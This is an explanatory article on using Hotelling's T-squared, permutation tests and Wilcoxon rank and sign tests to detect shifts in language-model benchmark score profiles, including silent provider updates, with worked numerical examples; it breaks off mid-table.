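# Rank tests and Hotelling's T-squared for detecting shifts in AI benchmark profiles

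## What a benchmark profile is and what counts as a shift

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and users of large language models usually run a suite of benchmarks covering, say, science, mathematics and instruction following, and get one score from each. The vector of these scores is the model version's benchmark profile. When a new version replaces an old one, the profile nearly always changes a little, and someone has to decide whether it changed by more than chance would explain.

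Hotelling's T-squared, which Harold Hotelling published in 1931, measures the distance between two average profiles, scaled by how much the scores vary and how they vary together. Rank tests use only the order of the scores, and sign tests use only the direction in which each score moved. One can also compare the two versions answer by answer, without using profiles.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. The newer model gained 3.8 percentage points on SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) and 3.2 on the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), but lost 2.0 on IFBench (instruction following). The unweighted average is a gain of 1.7 points, but a company whose software depends on replies in an exact format cares mostly about the loss on IFBench.

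### Changes that nobody announces

In that example the customer knows that the model changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. New weights, a revised system prompt, a safety classifier or a routing rule can each cause one. The paper examines nine companies that sell access to their own models through an API, which lets other software query a hosted model. All nine offer versioned names, but only two publish a central list showing which dated version each general-purpose name currently points to. None publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the model it evaluated. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Outside testing could help, but six of the nine companies have terms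 of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

External monitoring suggests that such changes are common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 API endpoints in a little over four months. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes drift in a Claude model even though the vendor documents its identifier as a fixed snapshot. One component of the measured bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single summary figure could have hidden the change.

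The main argument for testing a profile instead of an overall score is that the overall score can stay the same while individual scores shift. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned small models on harmful advice. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven dimensions of behaviour did not change, although two of the dimensions shifted clearly. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found that structured-output tasks drifted across Claude versions while database and login code stayed stable. They also saw a database function from one model pass every test one day and fail one the next, which they interpreted as a sign of an unannounced change to the model. With three to five runs per prompt, ordinary randomness could also explain that result.

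A profile contains only the benchmarks that someone chose, so even a powerful test cannot detect a loss that those benchmarks don't measure. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, that limited the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

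### The vocabulary of the tests

A benchmark profile is a vector *X* = (*X*₁, …, *X*ₚ) with one score for each of *p* benchmarks. A shift between two versions of a language model is a difference in the distribution that generates their profiles, most often in its mean or centre. Language models answer partly at random, so a second run of the same version gives a somewhat different profile even though no shift has occurred.

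A test raises an alarm when a statistic passes a threshold. Its size is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed, and evaluators usually set it at 5%. Its power is the probability of an alarm when a given shift is present. Evaluators can check the size directly by taking two independent samples from the same unchanged model and comparing them as if they came from different versions. Kaplan does this and calls it a null test. Over many repetitions, the proportion of comparisons that raise an alarm should match the test's stated size.

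A distribution-free test has the same null distribution (the distribution of its statistic when nothing has changed) for every score distribution in a stated class. The sign test is the simplest example. If each item's score is as likely to rise as to fall, then among *n* independent items whose scores changed, the number of rises has the same distribution as the number of heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin. The size of the changes and how irregularly they are spread don't matter.

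Many such guarantees rest on exchangeability. Observations are exchangeable if reordering them or swapping their version labels leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A permutation test uses this property by reshuffling the labels many times, recomputing the statistic each time, and checking how extreme the real value is among the reshuffled ones. Xie (2026) warns in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed systems, whose users, prompts and tools keep changing. Controlled benchmark runs avoid only some of these problems. If the old version's runs all date from July and the new version's from August, swapping the labels also mixes runs from different months, between which the provider's servers may have changed.

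Statisticians compare the efficiency of two tests using the asymptotic relative efficiency (ARE). This is the sample size the second test needs divided by the sample size the first needs for the same power, in the limit as the shift shrinks to zero. A value above 1 favours the first test. If the sign test has an ARE of 0.5 relative to another test, it needs about twice as many observations to reach the same power.

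### Four designs and four sample sizes

All of these terms assume a number of observations, which can be counted in several ways in benchmark data. The unit of observation is what counts as one data point in the test. Xu and Wu collected 45,000 answers from each model (500 SuperGPQA questions, 100 from Omni-MATH and 300 from IFBench, each asked 50 times), but none of the designs below has a sample size of 45,000.

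| Design | One observation | Sample size | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The vector of *p* scores from one run of the whole suite | *K* runs per version | The run vectors of both versions have the same mean |
| Several measures per item | The vector of differences between versions on one item | *N* items | The mean difference vector is zero |
| Separate item sets | The difference between versions on one item of one benchmark | *N*₁, …, *N*ₚ items | The mean difference is zero on every benchmark |
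| Benchmarks as observations | The difference in score on one benchmark | *p* benchmarks | The differences centre on zero |

Repeated runs fit the textbook form of Hotelling's test most directly. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) emphasises that the same model on the same task can reason differently, answer differently and cost a different amount each time. The evaluator judges the shift against this spread between runs. Fifty runs of each version give two samples of 50 vectors. Adding questions to the suite makes each vector less variable but does not add vectors. Because the model answers the questions of different benchmarks in separate calls, the errors within a run are uncorrelated across benchmarks unless something common to the whole run, such as the server configuration that day, affects them together.

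Scoring each item on several measures gives a different kind of vector. The measures might be correctness, compliance with the required format, and cost. IFBench scores each reply both strictly and loosely. For each item, the evaluator subtracts the old version's measures from the new version's, then tests whether the resulting vectors average zero. Here the components are correlated, since a reply that fails the loose scoring will normally fail the strict one too. With IFBench alone, the sample size would be 300.

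If the evaluator asks each of those 300 prompts 50 times, there are still 300 observations, not 15,000. The evaluator averages the repeats first, which makes each item's difference more precise. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), a study of 2,000 items with ten answers each, likewise treats the items as the units of change and the repeated answers as occasions of measurement. Rewording a question does not create a new observation either. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two traits and six paraphrases of every question, and counts 30 independent units per trait, not 180.

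In an ordinary suite, each benchmark has its own set of items. A question in SuperGPQA has no counterpart among the prompts in IFBench, so the evaluator can't form item vectors and has only *p* average differences, each with its own standard error. When the item sets are drawn independently, the sampling errors of these differences are uncorrelated, so their covariance matrix is diagonal. This holds even if the true changes are correlated, for example because versions that improve at mathematics also tend to improve at physics.

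Treating the benchmarks themselves as observations is appealing because it requires only published scores, but it leaves a sample size of three in the GPT example. Even if all three scores had risen, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.25, and at least six benchmarks must move the same way before it can fall below 0.05. This approach also changes the question to whether the new version tends to score higher across benchmarks of this sort, so real gains on half the suite can cancel real losses on the other half.

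### Why one profile per version is not enough

Often the only data are two rows of a results table, one profile for each version, so each group has a single observation vector. The within-group covariance estimate then has *n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2 = 0 degrees of freedom, and Hotelling's statistic is undefined. A permutation test can't detect a shift either, because the only two ways to assign the labels give the same distance between the profiles, so the p-value is always 1.

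Suppose each GPT model had answered every question once, with the same three differences of +3.8, +3.2 and −2.0 points. Call an item a flip if one version answers it correctly and the other does not. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two versions are equally accurate, the variance of the difference in their scores is the flip probability divided by the number of items. With flips on 10% of items, the standard errors for the three benchmarks are 1.4, 3.2 and 1.8 points. Dividing each difference by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them gives 9.4, which is above the 5% threshold of 7.8 for three independent normal errors. With flips on 20% of items, the sum drops to 4.7 and the test detects no shift. The result depends on the flip rate, which the two profiles do not include.

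Item-level records or repeated runs can supply the missing noise estimate. The evaluator can instead use past runs of the old version by assuming that the new version is equally variable, but an update may make that assumption false.

### These items, or items like them

Even with item-level records, the evaluator has to decide which variation counts as noise. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

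For example, suppose each of two versions answers 100 questions and would give the same answers if asked again. The new version gets seven right that the old one missed, and misses five that the old one got right. Its accuracy on these 100 questions is certain to be two points higher. As evidence about similar questions, though, this result is like getting seven heads in twelve coin tosses, and a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 77% of the time.

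In general, let *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ be the probabilities that the old and the new version answer item *i* correctly, and let each version answer each of *N* items *K* times, independently. If the items are a random draw from a population, then

variance of the mean difference = (1/*N*) × [ Var(*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) + E( *a*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ) + *b*ᵢ(1 − *b*ᵢ) ) / *K* ].

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first term data noise and the second prediction noise. More answers per item shrink only the second term. If the items are fixed, only the second term counts, with the expectation taken as an average over those items. Repeated runs of the suite also reveal only prediction noise, so an evaluator who runs a suite fifty times and tests the fifty vectors has tested only for a change on those items, even if the write-up states a more general conclusion.

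How much it matters whether problems are treated as fixed or drawn afresh depends on the data. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, studied the share of problems that a model solves at least *k* times in 128 attempts. In a distribution fitted to real answers, most problems were nearly always or nearly never solved, so the variance with the problems fixed was typically about 6% of the variance with problems drawn afresh. For a single model's score, reruns do little to reduce the larger source of noise, which is the choice of problems. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, estimate from 16 models on 99 programming problems that unlimited reruns would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. They still recommend two or three runs, which are enough to estimate both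 components of the variance.

Comparing two versions on the same items cancels much of the data noise, because an item that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Wang finds that prediction noise is then typically larger than the remaining data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference is about 11 points without pairing or averaging. Either pairing the items or averaging repeated answers lowers it to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

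Specialists disagree on whether to treat benchmark items as fixed or as a sample from a population by default. Ye considers comparing two models on the same problems a standard case for treating the problems as fixed. Wang thinks fixed items are rarely the point, since most people who read a benchmark score want to know about the ability behind it. The choice depends mostly on the purpose of the test. A change on a fixed set of items is enough to detect that a provider has altered a model, and counting the choice of items as noise reduces the test's power. A customer deciding whether to upgrade will send the model questions that are on no benchmark, so they need a result that applies to the wider population of questions.

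### Equal means or equal distributions

"Nothing has changed" can also mean two things. The null hypothesis of equal means is that the two versions have the same average profile. The null hypothesis of equal distributions is stronger, because it also requires the spread, the correlations and every other feature of the profiles' distributions to match.

Suppose an old version always solves the same 50 of 100 items and never solves the others, while a new version solves every item half the time. Both average 50, but the old version scores exactly 50 on every run, while the new version's score has a standard deviation of 5 points. A test of means should find no shift here, but a sufficiently sensitive test of distributions should detect one. The second result would be more useful to someone who relied on the 50 items the old version always solved.

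*Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) uses both kinds of test. Hotelling's T-squared and a nonparametric location test check whether paired differences average zero, while the energy and ball tests, which use distances between observations, check whether two samples share one distribution. The difference between these null hypotheses also affects calibration. Shuffling version labels is strictly justified only if the distributions are equal, so a permutation test based on a difference in means can, in some settings, exceed its stated size because the two versions differ in spread. The two nulls coincide if a version change can only shift the distribution without changing its shape. Many classical results on rank tests assume this, and the example above violates it.

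### Where the approaches disagree

Those who favour Hotelling's T-squared argue that an average over hundreds of items is close enough to normal for the test to keep its nominal false-alarm rate, and that using the correlations between scores adds power. Advocates of rank and sign tests want a false-alarm rate that does not depend on approximate normality. Others would test the individual answers, because they think a profile omits most of the information. The disagreement arises from four features of benchmark data: scores are discrete and often tied, their distributions can have heavy tails, items and runs depend on one another, and evaluators reuse the same benchmarks on successive versions.

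## The case for Hotelling's T-squared

Most decisions about a model version depend on its mean scores. A customer who sends a model thousands of requests a day gets roughly its average performance, and leaderboards rank models by averages. The usual tools for comparing models on one benchmark also compare means. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) brings paired t-tests, analysis of variance and mixed models into one framework and applies it to six open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test covering 14 subjects.

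Hotelling's T-squared extends the t-test from one mean to a vector of means. It tests the whole profile at once, with a single false-alarm rate. An evaluator who instead runs a separate 5% test on each of 20 independent benchmarks has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. T-squared also accounts for how the scores vary together, which can make a shift much easier to detect. Even Huang and Sen (2025), who review rank-based alternatives in *Multivariate Distribution-Free Nonparametric Testing*, count it among the most popular and useful multivariate two-sample tests.

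### The paired and two-sample statistics

Suppose an evaluator runs both versions *n* times in pairs, for example by starting one run of each at the same moment. For pair *i*, let *D*ᵢ be the vector of *p* differences in score, new minus old. Let *D̄* be the average of these vectors and *S* their sample covariance matrix, which has the variance of each benchmark's difference on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The paired statistic, also known as the one-sample statistic, is

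T² = *n* *D̄*ᵀ *S*⁻¹ *D̄*.

With a single benchmark this is the square of the ordinary paired t-statistic. If the runs are not paired, and there are *n*₁ runs of the old version with mean *X̄* and *n*₂ of the new version with mean *Ȳ*, the two-sample statistic is

T² = [*n*₁*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)] (*Ȳ* − *X̄*)ᵀ *S*ₚₒₒₗ⁻¹ (*Ȳ* − *X̄*).

The pooled matrix *S*ₚₒₒₗ is a weighted average of the two versions' sample covariance matrices, so the textbook test assumes that both versions have the same population covariance matrix.

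Because *S* is only an estimate, T² tends to be larger than it would be if the evaluator knew the true covariance matrix. For normal data there is an exact correction, which Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, derives for both cases. When there is no shift,

paired: T² × (*n* − *p*) / [*p*(*n* − 1)] follows an F distribution with *p* and *n* − *p* degrees of freedom;

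two-sample: T² × (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − *p* − 1) / [*p*(*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2)] follows an F distribution with *p* and *n*₁ + *n*₂ − *p* − 1 degrees of freedom.

As the number of runs grows and *p* stays fixed, the distribution of T² approaches a chi-squared distribution with *p* degrees of freedom. With three benchmarks and 50 runs of each version, as in Xu and Wu's data, the 5% threshold for T² is 8.3 from the F distribution and 7.8 from chi-squared. With two benchmarks and 20 pairs, the thresholds are 7.5 and 6.0, and using 6.0 would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 8.5%.

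Pairing removes variation that both members share, but it leaves fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the covariance matrix. *Hotelling's T² tests in paired and independent survey samples* compares the two designs and finds that the better choice depends on how strongly one vector in a pair predicts the other. There is good reason to pair answers to the same item, since *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports that the item scores of different models almost always covary positively. If the pairs are whole runs, they may share little beyond the time of day, and then pairing gains almost nothing.

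### Invariance and optimality

T² does not change if the evaluator rescales or mixes the scores. Converting response times from seconds to milliseconds, or replacing two scores with their sum and difference, multiplies every *D*ᵢ by an invertible matrix *A*. The mean becomes *AD̄* and the covariance matrix becomes *ASA*ᵀ, and the factors of *A* cancel in the formula for T².

T² can also be understood through t-tests. Any set of weights *w* turns a profile into a single weighted total, whose squared t-statistic is *n*(*w*ᵀ*D̄*)² / (*w*ᵀ*Sw*). Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Cramér-Type Moderate Deviation for Hotelling's T² Statistics*, express T² as the largest value of this statistic over all possible weights. The maximum occurs when *w* is proportional to *S*⁻¹*D̄*. Searching over all weights raises the threshold. With two benchmarks and 20 pairs, it rises from 4.4, the squared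 critical t-value for one total chosen in advance, to 7.5.

For normal data, no test with the same invariance is more powerful. The sample means and covariance matrix contain all the information about the shift, and T² is the only feature of them that stays the same under every invertible mixing. Its distribution depends on the true shift *δ* and the true covariance matrix Σ only through *n* *δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*, where *δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ* is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures the shift relative to the noise in each direction. Larger values of T² are always stronger evidence of a shift, so raising an alarm when T² is large gives the highest power among these tests at every distance.

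T-squared is optimal only among tests that treat all directions alike. An evaluator who knows beforehand which weighted total matters can do better by testing only that total.

### A worked example

An invented example has 20 paired runs on two benchmarks. The differences on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 2 points, and their correlation is 0.8, so the covariance matrix has 4 on the diagonal and 3.2 off it. In one scenario, the new version gains one point on average on the first benchmark and loses one on the second. In the other, it gains one point on average on both. Each benchmark's own t-statistic has the same magnitude in both scenarios, 1 / (2/√20) = 2.24.

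| Mean change | Correlation | T² | F | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1) | 0.8 | 50 | 23.7 | 0.00001 |
| (+1, +1) | 0.8 | 5.56 | 2.63 | 0.10 |
| Either | 0 | 10 | 4.74 | 0.02 |

The 5% critical value of F is 3.55, so with correlated differences T² detects the first shift easily and misses the second.

The two values of T² differ because the benchmarks usually rise and fall together, so the sum of the two scores varies a lot between pairs (variance 4 + 4 + 6.4 = 14.4) and their difference varies little (4 + 4 − 6.4 = 1.6). A change of (+1, +1) moves the sum by 2 points, with a standard error of 0.85, and leaves the difference unchanged, so it resembles the usual joint variation. A change of (+1, −1) moves the difference by 2 points, with a standard error of only 0.28. The t-statistics are 2.36 and 7.07, and their squares are the two values of T². The evaluator would need 180 pairs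 instead of 20 to get a T² of 50 from the shift that raises both scores.

Separate t-tests would do worse on the first shift. With a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% between the two tests, a t-statistic has to exceed 2.43 to be significant, and 2.24 falls short. T² pools the evidence, which helps even when the correlation is zero, as the last row of the table shows.

A T² alarm does not identify which benchmarks changed, but follow-up tests can. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, describe the closure method, under which the evaluator declares a change on a benchmark only if every test that includes it raises an alarm. With two benchmarks, these are the joint test and the benchmark's own test. For the change of (+1, −1), both benchmarks meet this condition at the 5% level, since 2.24 exceeds the single-test threshold of 2.09. The evaluator can report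 a gain on the first benchmark and a loss on the second while keeping the chance of any false report at 5%.

In the same example, T² misses the change of (+1, +1), which a plain t-test on the average of the two scores would detect because its statistic of 2.36 exceeds the critical value of 2.09. However, the t-test could not detect (+1, −1), which leaves the average unchanged. T² suits an evaluator who doesn't know which way an update will push the scores.

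### Which correlations matter

Supporters of T² often point out that benchmarks are correlated, but this can mean two things. One is that models that do well on one mathematics benchmark usually do well on another. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) estimates this kind of overlap from the similarity of the benchmarks' descriptions and uses it to weight them when pooling scores. The other is that the measurement errors in a single comparison vary together, which is what the covariance matrix in T² describes. Overlap between benchmarks is only weak evidence of how these errors vary together.

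A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for several measures of the same item, but much less so for repeated runs of a suite, where errors on different benchmarks are usually close to uncorrelated. When they are, T² is roughly the sum of the squared t-statistics, so the test still combines evidence across benchmarks but loses the large gain shown in the first row of the table.

### Size when the scores are not normal

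Benchmark scores are never exactly normal, so critics of T² object that the F distribution does not apply. Supporters have two replies, the first of which is the central limit theorem. A run's score is an average over hundreds of items, and *D̄* averages again over runs, so the chi-squared limit holds for any distribution with finite variances as the number of runs grows. Liu and colleagues bound the error of the chi-squared approximation.

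The second reply is that a permutation test has an exact size without assuming normality. In the two-sample case, the evaluator repeatedly shuffles the version labels and recomputes T² each time. If the two versions have the same distribution and the runs are exchangeable, the real T² is equally likely to take any rank among the recomputed values. A test that raises an alarm when the real T² falls in the top 5% therefore has a size of at most 5%, whatever the distribution of scores.

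For paired runs, swapping the labels within a pair reverses the sign of the whole vector *D*ᵢ. The evaluator must flip all its components together, since flipping them separately would destroy the correlation between benchmarks. With 20 pairs there are 2²⁰, or about a million, sign patterns, and a random sample of them is enough. With only five pairs there are 32 patterns, and because reversing every sign leaves T² unchanged, the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. With six pairs it can reach about 0.03.

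The evaluator can also create the required exchangeability by randomizing. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that in an experiment with matched pairs, random assignment within each pair justifies the exact test. For a planned upgrade, the evaluator can toss a coin to decide which version runs first in each pair of adjacent time slots. This is impossible for a silent update because the old version is no longer available.

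Rank tests are therefore not the only tests with an exact size. Unlike a permuted T², though, a rank statistic without ties has a null distribution that does not depend on the data, so a statistician can tabulate it once for given sample sizes. The permutation distribution of T² has to be computed for each data set, which takes seconds on a modern computer.

### When only the means are equal

An evaluator who cares only about means may want a test that rarely rejects when an update changes the spread of the scores but not their average. In that case, an ordinary permutation test can reject more often than its stated size. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that this happens because shuffling the labels mixes the two groups, which in large samples pairs each group's variance with the other group's sample size.

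Suppose the evaluator has 100 archived runs of the old version, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 10 runs of the new version, with a standard deviation of 3. The true variance of the difference in means is 1/100 + 9/10 = 0.91, but among the shuffled data sets it is about 1/10 + 9/100 = 0.19. The threshold is so much too low that a nominal 5% test of the raw difference raises a false alarm about 37% of the time.

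Studentising the statistic fixes this in large samples. It means dividing the difference by an estimate of its own standard error, recomputed after every shuffle. For profiles, the evaluator replaces the pooled covariance matrix with separate ones:

T² = (*Ȳ* − *X̄*)ᵀ (*S*₁/*n*₁ + *S*₂/*n*₂)⁻¹ (*Ȳ* − *X̄*).

Both this statistic and its permutation distribution approach chi-squared with *p* degrees of freedom whenever the means are equal, even if the covariance matrices differ. The test is still exact when the distributions are identical. Ritzwoller and colleagues tested the one-dimensional version on US earnings data, with 100 observations per sample and the two group means set equal. The plain permutation test produced too many false positives, while the studentised test's false-positive rate stayed close to the nominal level.

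*Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) extends the repair to other statistics, including the largest single t-statistic, by converting each permuted value with an estimate of its null distribution. Another simple precaution is to run both versions the same number of times, which makes the pooled and separate forms of T² identical. Xu and Wu's design, with 50 runs of each model, would need no change.

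### When the covariance matrix fails

The weakest part of T² is that it requires inverting the sample covariance matrix. With *n* pairs, this matrix has rank at most *n* − 1, and with two samples at most *n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2. If the suite has more benchmarks than that, some weighted total of the scores has an estimated variance of zero. The matrix is then singular (it has no inverse), so T² is undefined. Suites of 40 benchmarks are common, and few evaluators can pay for more than 20 runs of each version.

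The test loses power well before that limit. Five runs of each version on eight benchmarks are just enough to compute T², but the 5% threshold is about 15,000, compared with 15.5 from the chi-squared distribution. *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* (Chen and Qin, 2010) explains that standardising by the covariance matrix helps when there are few dimensions and hurts when there are many. When *p* is close to *n*, the estimated variances in some directions are far too small by chance. Inverting the matrix gives these directions the most weight, although they contain mostly noise.

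If the scores always sum to a constant, the covariance matrix stays singular however many runs are added. For example, if an evaluator records the shares of answers that are correct, wrong and refused, any two of them determine the third, so the differences sum to zero. The same problem occurs if the profile includes both an overall average and its components. The evaluator can drop one redundant score, and because of the invariance of T², the result does not depend on which one. A benchmark on which both versions always score 100% also makes the matrix singular.

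### Tests without the inverse

Zhidong Bai and Hewa Saranadasa proposed in 1996 to leave out the inverse and use the ordinary squared distance between the mean profiles. Noise alone makes this distance positive, so they subtract the amount expected from noise:

‖*X̄* − *Ȳ*‖² − (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) × (sum of the estimated variances).

They divide the result by its estimated standard deviation and compare the ratio with a normal distribution. Their theory assumes that *p* and *n* grow at the same rate and that both versions have the same covariance matrix.

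Chen and Qin remove both restrictions. When they expand the squared distance into products of pairs of profiles, some terms multiply a profile by itself. These terms provide no information about the shift, and controlling them is what requires *p* and *n* to be of similar size. Chen and Qin leave them out and keep

(average of *X*ᵢᵀ*X*ⱼ over *i* ≠ *j*) + (average of *Y*ᵢᵀ*Y*ⱼ over *i* ≠ *j*) − 2 × (average of *X*ᵢᵀ*Y*ⱼ),

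whose expected value is exactly the squared distance between the true means. The number of benchmarks can then be far larger than the number of runs.

Both tests ignore the direction of the shift relative to the correlations. In the worked example, the changes (+1, −1) and (+1, +1) are equally long, so the paired version of either statistic has the same value for both. If the evaluator treats the covariance matrix as known, both p-values are about 0.02. T² gives a higher p-value for the shared gain (0.10) but a much lower one for the opposed changes (0.00001). *Testing the equality of multivariate means when p>n* (2019) identifies the loss of power from ignoring correlations as the main drawback of such replacements. It instead applies Hotelling's test to smaller subspaces and combines the p-values.

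Without the inverse, the result also depends on the units. Response time recorded in milliseconds, for example, would outweigh every accuracy score. Feng describes variants that divide each score by its own estimated standard deviation. Changing the units doesn't affect these variants, but they still ignore the correlations.

With a common covariance matrix Σ, Chen and Qin's normal approximation requires tr(Σ⁴) to be small relative to [tr(Σ²)]², where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Roughly, this means that a few directions can't account for most of the variation. If a server setting moves all 40 benchmarks together, so that every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is 0.96, far from zero. *An approximate randomization test for high-dimensional two-sample Behrens-Fisher problem under arbitrary covariances* (2021) warns that both tests may have the wrong size when this condition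 fails. In the extreme case of a single dominant direction, a nominal 5% test has a size of about 7%, and a nominal 1% test about 4%. Permuting the labels restores the exact size if the runs are exchangeable.

Statistics that add up evidence over all benchmarks can also miss a large change on just one. Suppose there are 40 independent benchmarks and many runs, and one benchmark has a t-statistic of 4. The sum of the squared t-statistics is then about 16 + 39 = 55, just below the chi-squared threshold of 55.8. A Bonferroni-corrected test of each benchmark has a threshold of only 3.2, so it detects the change. An evaluator who mostly fears that an update will break one skill should also look at the largest t-statistic.

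### Uses on AI models in 2026

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent application. The researchers trained small transformers to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts, based on a history of earlier choices and rewards. Some theorists had argued that such a model behaves like a Bayesian reasoner. If so, sorting the history by reward should not affect its choices, because the order contains no information about the payouts.

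For each of 5,000 simulated environments, they recorded the model's probability of choosing each machine before and after the sorting, and took the difference. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the differences sum to 0, so they dropped one machine, computed the paired T² on the rest and compared it with a chi-squared distribution. Every such test on the basic model detected a shift, as did every test with a second transformation that replaced individual rewards but preserved each machine's average. When they rebuilt the model to ignore order, the differences after sorting were exactly zero, so no p-value could be computed. The tests still detected shifts under the second transformation.

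With 5,000 observations, T² can detect very small departures, so a tiny p-value does not show that a difference matters in practice. Two variants of the model failed the tests but performed about as well as a standard Bayesian method in some settings.

*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) uses the two-sample T² to compare the colours that models and people associate with a word, plotted as points on a two-dimensional colour chart. Each model contributes its top five answers, which are hardly independent draws, so it is doubtful that the F distribution applies. *POP-CORN* (2026) uses the pooled form in validating a neural network that finds coronal holes, dark regions in the Sun's outer atmosphere. Its appendix treats p-values above 0.05 as significant, the reverse of the usual rule.

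None of these studies concerns benchmark profiles, so the case for using T² on them rests on statistical theory and the test's record in other fields. Nobody has yet shown on real model updates how often the run-to-run correlations are strong enough to give T² a clear advantage over separate t-tests.

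## The case for classical rank and sign tests

An evaluator who uses a rank or sign test can list every possible order of the scores, or every pattern of rises and falls, and count how often each result would arise by chance. The test's false-positive rate therefore does not depend on normally distributed scores or large samples. Ignoring how far the scores moved discards information, as critics point out, but the tests usually lose little power on a single benchmark and can gain power when scores are heavy-tailed. Extending them to whole profiles of benchmark scores is harder.

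### Counting signs, ranks and labels

The simplest case is one benchmark with *n* paired differences *D*₁, …, *D*ₙ, new version minus old, none of them zero. The sign test counts the positive ones and compares the count with the number of heads in *n* fair coin tosses. With 20 pairs, a two-sided 5% test signals a shift when at least 15 differences have the same sign, which happens by chance 4.1% of the time.

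Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945, gives more weight to larger changes. The evaluator ranks the differences by absolute value from 1 to *n*, then adds up the ranks of the positive ones. With three differences, there are eight sign patterns, which give rank sums of 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each pattern has probability 1/8 if the differences are independent and symmetric around zero, meaning that a change of +3 is as likely as a change of −3. Under the same assumptions, the sum for *n* differences has mean *n*(*n* + 1)/4 and variance *n*(*n* + 1)(2*n* + 1)/24.

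The signed-rank test assumes that the differences are symmetric, a stronger condition than the sign test needs. If half of the differences are small losses and half are large gains, the gains take all the top ranks, and with enough data the signed-rank test rejects the null hypothesis even though gains and losses are equally frequent. In paired runs, symmetry holds if the version labels within a pair are exchangeable. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, recommends the signed-rank test for ordinal scores and for continuous scores that are not normal.

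For unpaired runs, Wilcoxon's rank-sum test (or Mann-Whitney test) pools *n*₁ runs of the old version with *n*₂ of the new one, ranks all *N* = *n*₁ + *n*₂ scores, and adds up the new version's ranks. If the runs are exchangeable, every set of *n*₂ ranks is equally likely to belong to the new version. With four runs of each version there are 70 such sets, so the chance that the new version takes the top four places is 1/70, and the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The critical value is the same for every continuous distribution (Deb, Bhattacharya and Sen, 2021, *Pitman Efficiency Lower Bounds for Multivariate Distribution-Free Tests Based on Optimal Transport*). Replacing response times with their logarithms doesn't change the result either, because it preserves their order.

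### Efficiency against the t-test

The power lost by discarding magnitudes depends on how far a small shift *θ* moves each statistic relative to its standard deviation. Let the differences before the shift have a density *f* that is symmetric around zero, with variance σ².

- The mean moves by *θ* and has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*.
- The share of positive differences, which is the sign test's statistic, moves by about *θf*(0) and has a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*).
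- The signed-rank statistic is nearly equivalent to the share of pairs for which *D*ᵢ + *D*ⱼ is positive. This share moves by about 2*θ*∫*f*² and has a standard deviation of about 1/√(3*n*).

The sample size a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of movement divided by standard deviation. The asymptotic relative efficiency (ARE) against the t-test is therefore

sign test: 4σ² *f*(0)²;

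signed-rank test: 12σ² (∫*f*²)².

The second formula also holds for the rank-sum test, with *f* as the density of the scores. For normal differences with variance 1, ∫*f*² is 1/(2√π), so the ARE is 3/π, or 0.955. *Efficiency of nonparametric e-tests* (2022) describes this as wasting about one observation in 22. Mood's *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Nonparametric Two-Sample Tests* finds the same value for the rank-sum test and 2/π, or 0.637, for a median test, the two-sample counterpart of the sign test.

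| Distribution | Sign test | Wilcoxon tests | Normal-score test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.333 | 1 | unbounded |
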